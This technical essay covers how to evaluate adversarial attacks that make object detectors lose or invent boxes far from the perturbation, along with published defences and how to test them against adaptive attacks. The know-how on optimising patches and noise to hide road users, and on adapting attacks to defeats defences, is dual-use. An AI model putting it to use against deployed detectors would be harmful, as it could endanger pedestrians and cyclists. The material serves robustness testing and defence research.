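A search produces an altered image and two lists of boxes, one predicted on the clean image and one on the altered image. The tester first has to match the new boxes to the clean ones, and then determine whether the attack caused the differences. A rounding difference on a graphics card or an ordinary bird pasted into the image can also make a detector lose a distant box.

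### Pairing clean and new boxes

Repeatedly pairing the two boxes with the highest IoU and removing both from the lists can report errors that did not happen. Suppose two clean boxes of equal height, each 100 pixels wide, start at columns 100 and 152, and the new boxes, of the same size, start at columns 125 and 71. The best single pair is 100 with 125, at an IoU of 0.60. That leaves 152 with 71, at 0.10, so the second object appears lost. Pairing 100 with 71 and 152 with 125 gives 0.55 and 0.57, so neither object appears lost.

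Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by choosing the one-to-one pairing with the largest total overlap, and they allow pairs only within a class. Standard numerical libraries include a solver for this problem. A complete procedure could run as follows:

1. Run the detector on both images with a very low confidence threshold, such as 0.01, and save everything. Apply the real threshold, say 0.5, afterwards. If a box falls below it, the saved output shows how far it fell. Check that the extra boxes do not fill the detector's cap.

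2. Set aside every clean or new box that touches the perturbation mask. These boxes go in their own column.

3. Among the remaining boxes above the real threshold, pair those of the same class with an IoU of at least 0.5, one to one, so that the total overlap is as large as possible.

4. Pair leftover boxes of different classes with an IoU of at least 0.5. These are class changes. Then pair leftover boxes of the same class with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5.

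5. Any clean box still without a partner is lost. Any new box without a partner is a ghost detection if it overlaps no clean box by more than 0.1, and an extra box otherwise.

### The kinds of error

Doan and colleagues observed five outcomes in boxes far from their noise. A box changed size, a detected object disappeared, or a ghost appeared. The other two outcomes were improvements, in which the detector found an object it had missed on the clean image or dropped a ghost it had produced there.

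A tester needs ground truth (boxes drawn by people) to tell all five apart. From the two outputs alone, a newly found object looks the same as a new ghost, and a dropped ghost looks the same as a lost object. Doan and colleagues treat the clean prediction as correct in their search, so removing a ghost is rewarded the same as hiding a cyclist.

Comparing with the clean prediction is enough if the tester only wants to show that distant pixels influence a box, because any change proves that. It is also the only option for unlabelled images from the tester's own camera. The tester needs ground truth to claim that the attack makes the detector less accurate or a street less safe. This rarely requires labelling a whole dataset, since a person can look at just the boxes that changed.

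The list by Doan and colleagues omits two common errors, in which the detector gives an object the wrong class or several boxes. Both are among the six error types that Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) define in *TIDE*, a toolbox that sorts a detector's mistakes by comparing its boxes with ground truth. *TIDE* treats a box as well placed if its IoU with the object is at least 0.5, and as unrelated to the object if its IoU is at most 0.1. The table adapts these types to compare boxes with the clean prediction instead of ground truth.

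| Error | Rule | Nearest type in TIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Changed box | Same class, IoU from 0.1 to 0.95 | Localisation error, if the IoU is below 0.5 |
| Class change | Other class, IoU of at least 0.5 | Classification error |
| Lost box | Clean box without a partner | Missed object |
| Extra box | New box without a partner that overlaps a clean box by more than 0.1 | Duplicate, if the class matches and the IoU is at least 0.5 |
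| Ghost detection | New box that overlaps no clean box by more than 0.1 | Background error |

TIDE's sixth type, a box with both the wrong class and a poor position, counts here as a lost box and an extra box. The limit of 0.95 is a starting value, and the tester should lower it if random noise in the mask already moves boxes past it.

These error types describe the output but don't explain it. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of how detectors come to miss objects, found that TIDE's localisation errors mostly corresponded to failures in the detector's classifier. A badly placed box may therefore appear in the output because a well-placed candidate scored too low. The raw candidates from step 1 show whether this happened.

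### The damage score

The genetic search of Doan and colleagues needs a single number for the damage, which it tries to make small. For each clean box, the algorithm finds the new box of the same class with the highest IoU, and then averages these values over the clean boxes:

$$\mathrm{obj}_{degrad} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{b \in C}\ \max_{\substack{b' \in N \\ \mathrm{class}(b') = \mathrm{class}(b)}} \mathrm{IoU}(b, b')$$

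Here $C$ is the set of clean boxes and $N$ is the set of new ones. If a clean box has no new box of its class, its term is 0. An unchanged output scores 1.

Suppose the clean prediction contains a car, a cyclist and a pedestrian. On the altered image, the car's box has shrunk to an IoU of 0.62, the cyclist has no box, and the pedestrian's box is unchanged. The score is (0.62 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.54. If the detector also reports ghosts, such as a person in an empty part of the road, the score is still 0.54 however many there are, because the sum covers only boxes from the clean prediction. The search therefore does not favour images that produce ghosts, and those that Doan and colleagues found were by-products.

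The score is also the same whether a cyclist is relabelled as a pedestrian or disappears, provided no other cyclist is near, although a car that brakes for both classes would react very differently to the two errors. Because the pairing is not one to one, a lost object can also be matched to a neighbour's box. If two pedestrians' boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.4 and one box vanishes, the score is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, whereas a one-to-one pairing gives 0.5.

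The score does not include confidence. If a box's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.51 and the threshold is 0.5, the score stays at 1, so the search has no signal that it is close to success.

The scores used to compare DETR with YOLOv5 may also include a good deal of local damage. The noise covered the right half of each image, and the published algorithm averages over all clean boxes, including those under the noise. Doan and colleagues don't mention leaving out the boxes on the right. If a street has five cars and the noise erases the two on the right but leaves the three on the left unchanged, the score is 0.6, about the value they give as an example of a reasonable drop in performance. Their example images do show changes on the left. A tester who reuses the score should restrict $C$ to the target boxes.

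Rosenfeld and colleagues use a score that penalises extra boxes by dividing the total overlap of the paired boxes by the number of clean boxes or new boxes, whichever is larger. In the example with the car, the cyclist and the pedestrian, one ghost leaves the score at 0.54 because the detector also lost a box. A second ghost lowers it to 1.62/4 = 0.41. Ghosts lower this score only once they outnumber the lost boxes, so it cannot replace separate counts either.

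### One count per error type

Isaku and colleagues counted each type of error separately when they tested detectors that find laptop screws. They placed the perturbations on or near the objects, so the results don't measure distant effects, but they do show that a single count can hide errors. For one model, the 40 perturbations per image caused on average about 7.2 wrong classes, 2.0 cases of conflicting boxes and less than one missed screw. A tester who recorded only missed objects would have called this model nearly robust. For the most robust model, badly placed boxes were the most common error, at about 2.7 per image.

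A perturbation that caused no error still counted as a violation if it shifted the confidence, or the IoU with the true box, by more than 0.05. In the weakest model, 17.8 percent of the perturbations that caused no error shifted the confidence this far, compared with about 1 percent in the strongest. Measuring these shifts lets a tester report that a detector came close to failing.

The definition of a lost box is open to dispute. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* shows patched images in which the score dropped to almost zero although the detector did not miss anyone completely. In some, the detector split one person's box into several fragments. In others, the only box covered just the upper body, and its IoU with the whole person was below 0.5. A car would probably brake in both cases, so the paper counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps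 the true one at all, and an image as successfully attacked if at least one person is hidden.

This rule is less likely to exaggerate the attack's success, but it is too strict in a crowd, where a success counts as a failure if a neighbour's box overlaps the missing person's by a single pixel. The simplest approach is to record the largest IoU between each lost box and any new box, so that readers can apply whichever definition they prefer.

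A few rates can summarize the errors over many images. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which attacks detectors for radar images, reports two of them alongside mAP. Its patch made the detector miss 41 percent of objects and produce 1.02 false boxes per image, compared with about 30 percent and 0.67 for the best earlier patch. In a non-local test, the tester would calculate both rates only from boxes that do not touch the mask, and would also report the shares of target boxes that changed shape or class.

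### How false boxes on the patch distort mAP

Average precision depends on how the boxes rank by confidence. If a detector finds all 10 objects of a class in the test images with a confidence of 0.8 and makes no false boxes, its average precision is 100. If a patch then causes 10 false boxes of that class with a confidence of 0.95, they rank above the correct ones, so only 10 of the 20 boxes are correct when all the objects have been found. Average precision drops to 50, though every object still has its box. With 90 false boxes it drops to 10. If the false boxes had a confidence of 0.3, they would rank last and average precision would stay at 100.

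False boxes lower only the average precision of their own class. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, so a patch that the detector reports only as a television can take at most 5 points off the mean. The mean fell by 74 points in the first DPatch test, so the detector must either have missed other objects or reported other classes on the patch as well.

Two published methods correct for these boxes. Before calculating mAP, Saha and colleagues remove false boxes that overlap the patch, because an attacker can create such boxes without exploiting context. Lovisotto and colleagues ignore every detection and ground-truth box with more than half of its area on the patch.

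The rules differ for boxes somewhat larger than the patch. A false box of 100 by 100 pixels around the 64-by-64 patch used on DETR has 41 percent of its area on the patch. Lovisotto and colleagues would count this box as an error, but Saha and colleagues would not. The half-area rule also keeps boxes around large real objects when those boxes contain the whole patch.

The definition of a non-local attack requires a stricter rule, which excludes every clean, new or ground-truth box that touches the mask. The tester must use the same rule when scoring the clean image. Otherwise, a false box that the detector always reports at the mask's location would count before the attack but not after it, and the attack would seem to improve the detector.

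Even a corrected mAP does not show how many objects disappeared. *BadDet+* (2026) gives an example from backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that a trigger in the image later makes objects disappear. One such attack reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 3.75, but only 44 percent of the objects disappeared. For FCOS, a single-stage detector, the figures were 4.89 and 29 percent, and for DINO they were 0.19 and 98 percent. The mAP fell below 5 on all three detectors, but Faster R-CNN and FCOS still found most of the objects.

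If a report has to include mAP, the tester can at least break down the loss. TIDE corrects one type of error at a time, always starting from the original output, then recalculates average precision and reports the gain. For a patch attack, this shows how much average precision recovers when the ghosts are removed, and how much when the missed objects no longer count. When Bolya and colleagues instead corrected one type after another without undoing the earlier corrections, as COCO's analysis tool does, the importance of each type changed drastically with the order. The separate gains do not add up to the total loss, so they should not be presented as shares of it.

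### Controls

The simplest control is to run the same image twice. A graphics card can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In *Detectable by Design* (2026), which finds key points on 3D objects, two runs with the same seed differed by less than 0.0003, which occasionally reversed a decision in non-maximum suppression. The same can happen in a box detector when two overlapping candidates have nearly equal scores.

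Switching hardware between the clean and the altered run can cause differences unrelated to the attack. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) describes a model that gave different boxes on a CPU and a GPU. The outputs agreed closely up to the detection head, but the software then ordered candidates with tied scores differently before suppression. Sorting them by score and then by position restored the agreement. The tester should run both images on the same machine at the same numerical precision, at least ten times each, and discard any box that does not appear in every rerun.

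A control with random noise in the same mask tests whether the attack's pattern matters or any disturbance would have the same effect. If the attack is faint noise with a cap on the change to each colour value, the tester moves every value in the mask up or down at random by the full cap. No perturbation under the same cap can be larger in total, so the control cannot be dismissed as too weak. If the attack is a patch, the control is a patch of random colours.

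One random draw of noise is not enough, because even if a box survives 20 draws, the chance of losing it to such noise could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If noise removes the box, the effect is still non-local, but the box was fragile and the search contributed little.

**Plain and out-of-context patches.** A patch also hides what was there before, and it adds a conspicuous new thing to the scene. A white or grey patch tests the first effect, and a patch showing an ordinary object from another photograph tests the second. Saha and colleagues ran both, as well as random noise, in the same corner as their adversarial patch:

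| Patch in the corner | mAP of YOLOv2 |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0 |
| White | 76.3 |
| Random noise | 76.2 |
| Object from another image | 75.9 |
| Adversarial | 55.4 |

The three harmless patches changed the mean by at most 0.3 points, so the drop of about 20 points comes from the optimised pattern. The controls are noisier for single classes. The white patch raised the score for trains by 1.5 points, and the out-of-context object lowered the score for boats by 1.6. A difference of a point or two in one class is therefore not evidence of an attack. A shuffled copy of the adversarial patch would be a useful extra control because it has the same colours without the pattern.

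**Confidence margins.** The margin is the difference between a box's clean confidence and the threshold. Boxes with a small margin appear and disappear even without an attack. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) shows two frames taken 0.03 seconds apart that look the same to a person. Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, found three of the four people in each frame, but not the same three. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, has a rule for this "detector flicker", in which an object that is still visible falls below the threshold for a frame or two.

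A lost box counts as strong evidence only if its confidence fell much more than in any control. A drop from 0.52 to 0.48 doesn't qualify if random noise changes the same box's confidence by 0.05. The tester can also choose only targets with a confidence of at least about 0.7 on the clean image, but should then report how many boxes this excludes, since small and distant objects often score lower.

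Testing an attack on several images and seeds gives a more reliable success rate. If an attack hides 6 of 40 target boxes, the measured rate is 15 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 7 to 29 percent. The uncertainty is larger still when boxes share an image, because they are not independent, so 40 boxes from 40 images give a more precise estimate than 40 boxes from 5.

Comparing the same boxes under the attack and under random noise gives a sharper test. Suppose seven boxes vanish only under the attack and none vanish only under the noise. If the two were equally harmful, the probability that all seven would vanish under the attack rather than the noise would be 1 in 128.

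Repeating the search with a new random seed shows whether the result depends on a lucky start. Repeating the training with a new seed gives a different detector of the same design, as with the 25 models of each kind that Doan and colleagues trained. A tester judging one finished product needs to vary only the search seed, but a claim about a whole architecture requires varying both.

### How often distant boxes change without an attack

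Pasting ordinary objects into a scene gives a base rate against which to judge an attack. Rosenfeld and colleagues counted a position as affected if their overlap score fell below a threshold. For positions where the pasted object covered no part of an original box, the share depends heavily on this threshold:

| Threshold for the score | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected positions | 2.4% | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% | 22.4% |

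At least one box moved slightly or changed in some other way at more than a fifth of positions, so a changed box with an IoU of 0.98 means nothing by itself. Serious damage was much rarer. These figures are rough because they come from only 29 images and neighbouring positions, 5 pixels apart, tend to give similar results.

Most of the damage did not depend on changes of class. When Rosenfeld and colleagues allowed boxes of different classes to match, the share of affected positions at the 0.5 threshold, including positions with overlap, fell only from 20.6 to 15.9 percent.

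In *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, Wang and Su (2019) ran a larger test on eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Their tool cuts an object out of one photograph and inserts it into another without overlapping any existing object. It then discards the detector's box for the inserted object and compares the remaining boxes with the clean prediction. It counts the image as an error if a box is missing, a new one appears, or a box has changed so much that its IoU with the original is below 0.5.

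In a first experiment, a bird was inserted into 50 COCO images. At random positions, it caused an error in 1,454 of 14,850 images (9.8 percent). Close to an existing object, it caused an error in 2,529 (17.0 percent). The effect thus weakens with distance even without optimisation, although distances in pixels are not reported.

The rate at random positions varied widely between detectors, from 3.5 percent for a small SSD model to 23.2 percent for Google's service, so a base rate from one detector is of little use for another. The services have surely changed since 2019 as well. A tester should measure the rate on the detector being tested, with the same images and gaps as in the attack.

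These rates are per image. In the bird experiment, each detector found about 3.7 objects per image on average. If each error involved one box, a bird at a random position changed any given box at most about 2.6 percent of the time. An attack that hides 40 percent of its target boxes is clearly above that rate, while one that hides 3 percent is only slightly above it.

In the main experiment, 38,345 of 292,206 images, or 13.1 percent, contained an error. That figure is not a base rate for distant changes, because the tool inserted objects near existing ones and, after each success, tried positions closer to the centre of the group. Wang and Su resent about 800 of the failing images to the services and inspected the results by hand. They found only objects that had vanished or appeared from nothing, and no wrong classes or badly placed boxes. Rosenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, report that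 some objects changed class even though the pasted object did not overlap them.

### A sample record

The record below describes an invented test using the car, cyclist and pedestrian from the worked example. The first table lists the information that is the same for all boxes.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Detector A, training seed 3 of 5 |
| Input | 640 by 640 pixels; no difference outside the mask at the first layer |
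| Thresholds | Confidence 0.5, raw output saved from 0.01; suppression at 0.7; at most 300 boxes |
| Mask | 64-by-64 patch, 8 pixels from the left and top edges |
| Predicted reach | 250 pixels, from the gradient map |
| Search | White-box, 1,000 steps, best of 5 random starts |
| Reruns | 10 of each image, all identical |
| Other training seeds | Cyclist lost on 3 of 5 models, with a new search for each |

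The second table has one row per box. The two columns before the error column show the confidence under 20 patches of random colours and under one patch with an ordinary object.

| Box | Truth | Gap | Clean | Attacked | IoU | Random patches | Object patch | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Car | 322 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.90 | Changed box |
| Cyclist | Cyclist | 234 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.59–0.66 | 0.57 | Lost box |
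| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | 480 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.88 | None |
| Person | Nothing | 371 | 0.31 | 0.58 | – | 0.27–0.35 | 0.44 | Ghost |
| Car | Nothing | 0 | – | 0.97 | – | – | – | On the patch, set aside |

The cyclist is the clearest result. Its confidence fell by 0.42, while the random patches lowered it by at most 0.05 and the ordinary object lowered it by 0.07. The new person counts as a ghost under the rules, but the detector already gave that spot a score of 0.31 on the clean image. The ordinary object alone raised the score to 0.44, so part of the effect does not come from the optimised pattern.

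The car would count as correct in any score that uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, although its box lost more than a third of its width. Under the random patches its IoU never fell below 0.96, so the change is real. It happened at a gap of 322 pixels, beyond the predicted reach of 250. Gradient maps predict the effect of visible patches poorly, so the prediction may have been too low. The tester should still trace the change through the detector's modules, since a path that doesn't depend on distance would also explain it.

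## Reducing the effect and checking the fix

A detector that ignored everything outside an object's box would be immune to non-local attacks but less accurate. Saha and colleagues point to R-CNN, an early detector that ran its network separately on each candidate region and so could not use the rest of the scene. It was slower and less accurate than successors such as Faster R-CNN and YOLO, which process the whole image once. Fixes that make detectors more robust also reduce accuracy on clean images, increase running time or cause more false alarms.

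### Shrinking the filters

The bluntest fix is to shrink the detector's receptive field. Saha and colleagues replaced all filters after the 16th layer of YOLOv2 with 1-by-1 filters, which do not widen the receptive field. The mAP was then 59.6 with or without their corner patch. But the smaller filters lowered mAP by 17 points even without an attack, while the patch had lowered the original detector's mAP by 21 points.

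Detection of large objects seems to have worsened most. Average precision on clean images fell by 34 points for sofas and 33 for trains, but by only about 5 for cars. This fits an objection Saha and colleagues raise themselves, that smaller filters shrink the receptive field by the same amount for every object, so the detector sees only part of a large one.

### Training the detector to rely less on context

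Their main defence keeps the architecture and adds a penalty during training. For each detected box $B$ of class $c$, they compute how strongly the confidence $y^c$ depends on the activations $A^k_{ij}$ of layer 16, where $k$ is the channel and $(i,j)$ the position:

$$\beta_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|, \qquad \hat\beta_{ij} = \frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\hat\beta_{ij}$$

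$\hat\beta_{ij}$ is the share of the total gradient at one position. If 30 percent of the gradient lies outside the box, $\mathcal{L}$ is −0.7, and training pushes it towards −1, where all of the gradient lies inside the box. Unlike smaller filters, the penalty adapts to the size of each object.

Another defence changes the training images. Saha and colleagues cut an annotated object out of one photograph, pasted it at the same position in another, blurred its edge and deleted the labels of any objects it covered. A detector trained on such images learns to depend less on context because objects appear in the wrong surroundings.

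The table gives the mAP of each version of YOLOv2 on PASCAL VOC. The attack uses one corner patch per class, and the researchers trained new patches against each version. Adversarial training means training on attacked images, and here each patch was made in 30 or 2,000 steps.

| Defence | Clean | Attacked | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 56.2 | 21 |
| Penalty on gradients at layer 16 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 11 |
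| Pasted out-of-context objects | 65.7 | 60.4 | 5 |
| 1-by-1 filters | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0 |
| Penalty on gradients at the pixels | 65.8 | 49.0 | 17 |
| Adversarial training, 30 steps | 70.5 | 50.5 | 20 |
| Adversarial training, 2,000 steps | 64.0 | 41.6 | 22 |

The penalty at layer 16 scores best in both columns among the defended versions. With out-of-context training, the detector loses fewer points to the attack, but only because it starts 11 points lower. The last three defences make the detector perform worse under attack than it does with no defence.

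The best defence, the penalty, removed only about half of the damage, and less when the researchers made a new patch for every image. In that test, it raised the score under attack from 55.4 to 61.3. They didn't test the other defences this way. A stronger search for patches could lower the penalty's score, perhaps below the small filters' 59.6, which could not fall further.

The formula may explain why so much of the effect remains. It penalises the share of the gradient outside the box, not its absolute size, so the outside influence can stay large if the inside influence grows too. Training also evaluates the gradient on clean images, where it poorly predicts the effect of a visible patch. The penalty probably targets the right layers, because the patch had no effect with 1-by-1 filters after layer 16, so its influence must travel mostly through the later layers.

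*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) describes this defence as limited to a non-adaptive patch in the image corner. However, Saha and colleagues did adapt the patches to each defended model, so the fixed corner is the more serious limit. They did not test other positions or faint noise.

### Limiting how many features a patch can reach

A different approach bounds the damage by design. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang and colleagues use a classifier with small receptive fields, so that a patch can alter only a few of its features. For a patch $p$ pixels wide, a receptive field $r$ pixels wide and a stride of $s$, the number of affected features along each axis is at most

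$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

With a receptive field of 33 pixels and a stride of 8, a 32-pixel patch can alter at most 8 features in each direction. On a 48 by 48 feature map, that is 64 of 2,304 features, or under 3 percent. With a 483-pixel field and the same stride, the limit is 65 in each direction, which is more than the width of the map, so a patch in the middle could alter every feature.

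A few very large feature values can still decide the result, so PatchGuard looks for a small group of features with abnormally strong evidence for one class and masks it before combining the rest. This limits the attacker to modest values, which have little effect.

For some images, PatchGuard proves that the classifier's answer stays correct despite any single patch up to a stated size, wherever it is placed. It does not output bounding boxes, so it is only a building block for detectors. Small receptive fields also reduce accuracy on clean images. According to Xiang and Mittal, the best provably robust classifier in 2021 lost more than 20 percent of its clean accuracy on ImageNet.

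### Certified detectors

Xiang and Mittal's DetectorGuard avoids most of that loss in accuracy by running a small-field network beside an ordinary detector. The small-field network marks where objects seem to be. If it marks a cluster that no box from the ordinary detector covers, DetectorGuard raises an alert. If the ordinary detector reports a box where the small-field network finds nothing, DetectorGuard keeps the box. On COCO, this lowered YOLOv4's average precision only from 73.6 to 73.4, with false alerts on 1.6 percent of clean images.

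*ObjectSeeker*, by Xiang and colleagues, needs no second network. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, masks one side of each line and then the other, and runs the detector on all 120 masked images. If the original image contains one patch, some of the masked images contain none of it. ObjectSeeker then merges duplicate boxes and adds those found only in the masked images to the detector's output on the original image.

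Both papers report certified recall, the share of real objects for which the defence provably works. Xiang and colleagues compared the two methods using YOLOR, a single-stage detector, and a square patch covering 1 percent of the image. A patch is "far" if it is more than 10 percent of the image's width or height from the object's box, "near" if it is closer but still outside the box, and "on" if it touches the box.

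| Dataset and defence | Clean average precision | Far | Near | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, none | 94.3 | – | – | – |
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 93.2 | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| COCO, none | 70.3 | – | – | – |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 69.6 | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 69.8 | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |

Far and near patches both meet the definition of a non-local attack. The confidence threshold is set so that the detector finds 80 percent of objects on clean VOC images and 60 percent on clean COCO images, so certified recall cannot exceed those figures.

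The low figures for far patches reflect the defences more than the patches, because both defences limit the context available for recognising objects. In DetectorGuard, a far patch cannot alter any of the features that mark the object. The certificate fails only because the small-field network doesn't recognise the object, even on a clean image. In ObjectSeeker, some line separates a far patch from the object, so the object is intact in at least one masked image. The shortfall is probably mainly objects that the detector no longer finds with enough confidence when part of the scene is missing.

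### What a certificate guarantees

An ObjectSeeker certificate guarantees, for one object in one test image, that the output will include a box that has the right class and overlaps the object, whatever a single patch of a given size and shape contains and wherever it sits within a given group of positions. This holds even if the attacker knows the whole defence. A DetectorGuard certificate is weaker because it allows the defence to raise an alert instead, and it does not cover the class label.

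Neither certificate covers ghost detections, and "overlaps" can mean very little. ObjectSeeker certifies an object $b$ if, for every allowed patch position, some image with the patch blanked out yields a box $b_m$ of the right class with

$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b|}{|b|} > T$$

where $|b_m \setminus b|$ is the area of $b_m$ outside the object, $\tau$ is 0.6, and $T$ is the share of the object that the final box must cover. Suppose an object covers 10,000 pixels and the masked image yields a box over its left half, with nothing outside. The formula gives 0.6 × 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.3. The guarantee is 30 percent and not 50, because the attacker can plant a false box over 60 percent of the good one, and ObjectSeeker will then discard the good one as a duplicate.

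The main results use $T = 0$, so any overlap counts. A box that covers 30 percent of an object and nothing else has an IoU of 0.3, so an ordinary evaluation would count the object as missed. But for far and near patches, certified recall stayed almost constant until $T$ became large, so most of these boxes cover a good part of the object.

The certificate allows any change inside the patch region, so it also covers faint noise confined to that region, but not noise spread over the whole background. Defending against paired patches like those used against Deformable DETR requires pairs of masks. With two patches of 0.5 percent each, Xiang and colleagues certified 51.7 percent of objects against far patches, but they tested only 200 images.

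A tester can apply the same procedure to the half-image mask. If the perturbation can change only the right half, one image with that half blanked out is enough to certify objects on the left. Xiang and colleagues don't report this case, but their proof allows any region. The proof assumes that blanking removes every trace of the perturbation, so it fails if automatic contrast or another step spreads changes across the image.

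ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image when it uses 30 lines in each direction. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames per second with it on VOC, using eight graphics cards and other optimisations. DetectorGuard roughly doubles the running time on one card.

### Looking for the fooled region

Defences that find altered pixels cannot find a distant victim, whose pixels are unchanged. Nakka and Salzmann look for the victim instead, using the network's internal features. From training images, they compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class in each layer, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. A position with features $x$ then gets the score

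$$C(x) = \max_c\; -(x-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu_c)$$

Each layer's score for a pixel is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance from the pixel's features to the nearest class, a distance that accounts for how much each feature normally varies. A very low score means the features resemble no class. A small classifier combines the scores from all layers and predicts whether the attack has fooled that pixel.

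The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fooled pixel looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Across all attacks and networks, pixel-level AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98, with the lowest values for noise over the whole image. It was 0.87 to 0.92 when the noise was confined to the static background and the targets were cars and people. In that case, the largest change to any colour value averaged only 5 to 18 of 255 levels. For noise confined to a few small background regions, AUROC was 0.82 to 0.94.

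This is the most relevant run-time test, since it covers faint changes away from the target. But it is for semantic segmentation, not object detection. The attacks also targeted only the segmentation network, so nobody knows how well the test withstands an attacker who also keeps the features close to a class mean. An AUROC of 0.87 means many false alarms at any threshold that catches most fooled pixels. A tester could apply the same score to each position of a detector's feature map, but would need to measure its performance there.

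*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) presents SCEME, a system that checks whether each region of an image fits its context. SCEME links each region proposed by the first stage of Faster R-CNN to all the others and to the whole scene, and records how these links change the region's features. For each class, it trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, on normal records. SCEME flags a region labelled "speed limit sign" if the speed-limit autoencoder reconstructs its record badly. A separate autoencoder for background lets it also flag objects that an attack has hidden.

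The AUROC for regions was between 0.87 and 0.99 across six kinds of attack on VOC and COCO. SCEME caught 54 percent of 1,000 perturbed stop signs while flagging 0.1 percent of clean regions. At that false-positive rate, about a quarter of clean images would trigger an alarm if each had 300 regions and errors were independent between regions.

These attacks changed pixels only on the object itself or inside its box. SCEME relies on clean surroundings to expose an altered object, but a non-local attack alters the surroundings and leaves the object clean. In one of the paper's examples, a misclassified horse made SCEME flag an untouched person nearby, so an attack on one object can also cause a false alarm on another. The paper excludes attacks on the first stage of Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions, on the grounds that none were known. However, the faint background patches that Li, Bian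 and colleagues introduced in 2018 attack that stage. If no proposal covers an object, SCEME has no region to check.

### Removing or repainting patches

Other defences find a visible patch and erase it before detection. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares eleven defences on eleven detectors, using patches placed on people. Without a defence, average precision for people was 30.7. NutNet, which looks for image blocks unlike those in clean images, raised it to 76.5. PAD, which uses a large segmentation model, raised it to 76.1 but took about 30 seconds per image. In photographs of printed patches, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches.

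Against one patch on YOLOv3, NutNet reached 87.4 and ObjectSeeker 69.2. This test used a fixed attack, against which a guarantee brings no advantage. When the researchers adapted the attacks to the defences, PAD held up fairly well, but the attack easily got past SAC, which segments patches.

*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) repaints suspicious pixels instead of blanking them. A diffusion model, which generates images, redraws the image in two passes. Each pass uses one set of squares of a checkerboard to redraw the other. The defence then compares the redrawn image with the original, sorts the pixels into two groups by how much they changed, and replaces only the group that changed more. Ma and colleagues report an mAP of 89.3 at an IoU of 0.5 against hiding attacks and say the method also resists attacks adapted to it.

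None of this shows protection against distant patches, because the benchmark places patches on people, and Ma and colleagues describe hiding attacks as patches on the victim. Removal might work better on distant patches, because erasing a patch in the corner destroys no part of the object. Faint noise is harder to remove. If each colour value can change by at most 8/255, a pixel moves by at most 0.054 on the distance scale that Ma and colleagues use, where each colour runs from 0 to 1. Ordinary repainting errors are probably larger than that, so the sorting step would leave the noise in place.

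### Testing a fix

A fix tested only with attacks made for the original detector can look effective when it isn't. Saha and colleagues blurred attacked images with a 7-by-7 filter, which raised the mAP from 56.2 to 71.5. When they included the blur in the search for new patches, the mAP fell to 53.3, lower than with no defence. They also trained a network that recognised patched images with 98 percent accuracy. After they added a term to the search that rewarded fooling this network, its accuracy fell to 6 percent, and the patches still cut the detector's mAP to 57.7.

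1. Run the search against the complete defended system. If the defence can raise an alarm, add the alarm score to the loss. If it involves randomness, average the gradient over several runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* attributes PAD's resistance partly to gradients that are hard to optimise, so a defence of that kind also needs a search without gradients.

2. Check the search itself. Start some runs from the perturbation that beat the old detector. Then let the mask cover the object, where an attack should nearly always succeed. If it fails even there, the search is probably too weak to support any conclusion about distance.

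3. Repeat the distance sweep exactly as on the old detector, and plot both results together. Add new mask positions, since training against a patch in one corner may leave others open. Run faint noise and visible patches separately.

4. Compare clean results by class as well as on average. The penalty at layer 16 cost only 0.8 points of mean average precision, but potted plants fell from 56.8 to 51.7. Count missed objects at the confidence threshold in use, especially small or partly hidden ones, which are likely to depend most on context.

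5. Convert false alarms into a rate for the intended use. DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 raised an alert on 1.7 percent of clean KITTI images. At 30 frames per second, that averages one false alert every two seconds, although alerts on similar frames would probably come in bursts.

6. If the fix comes with a certificate, attack some of the certified objects anyway. A success within the certificate's limits means that the implementation has an error or that the image preparation breaks an assumption of the proof.
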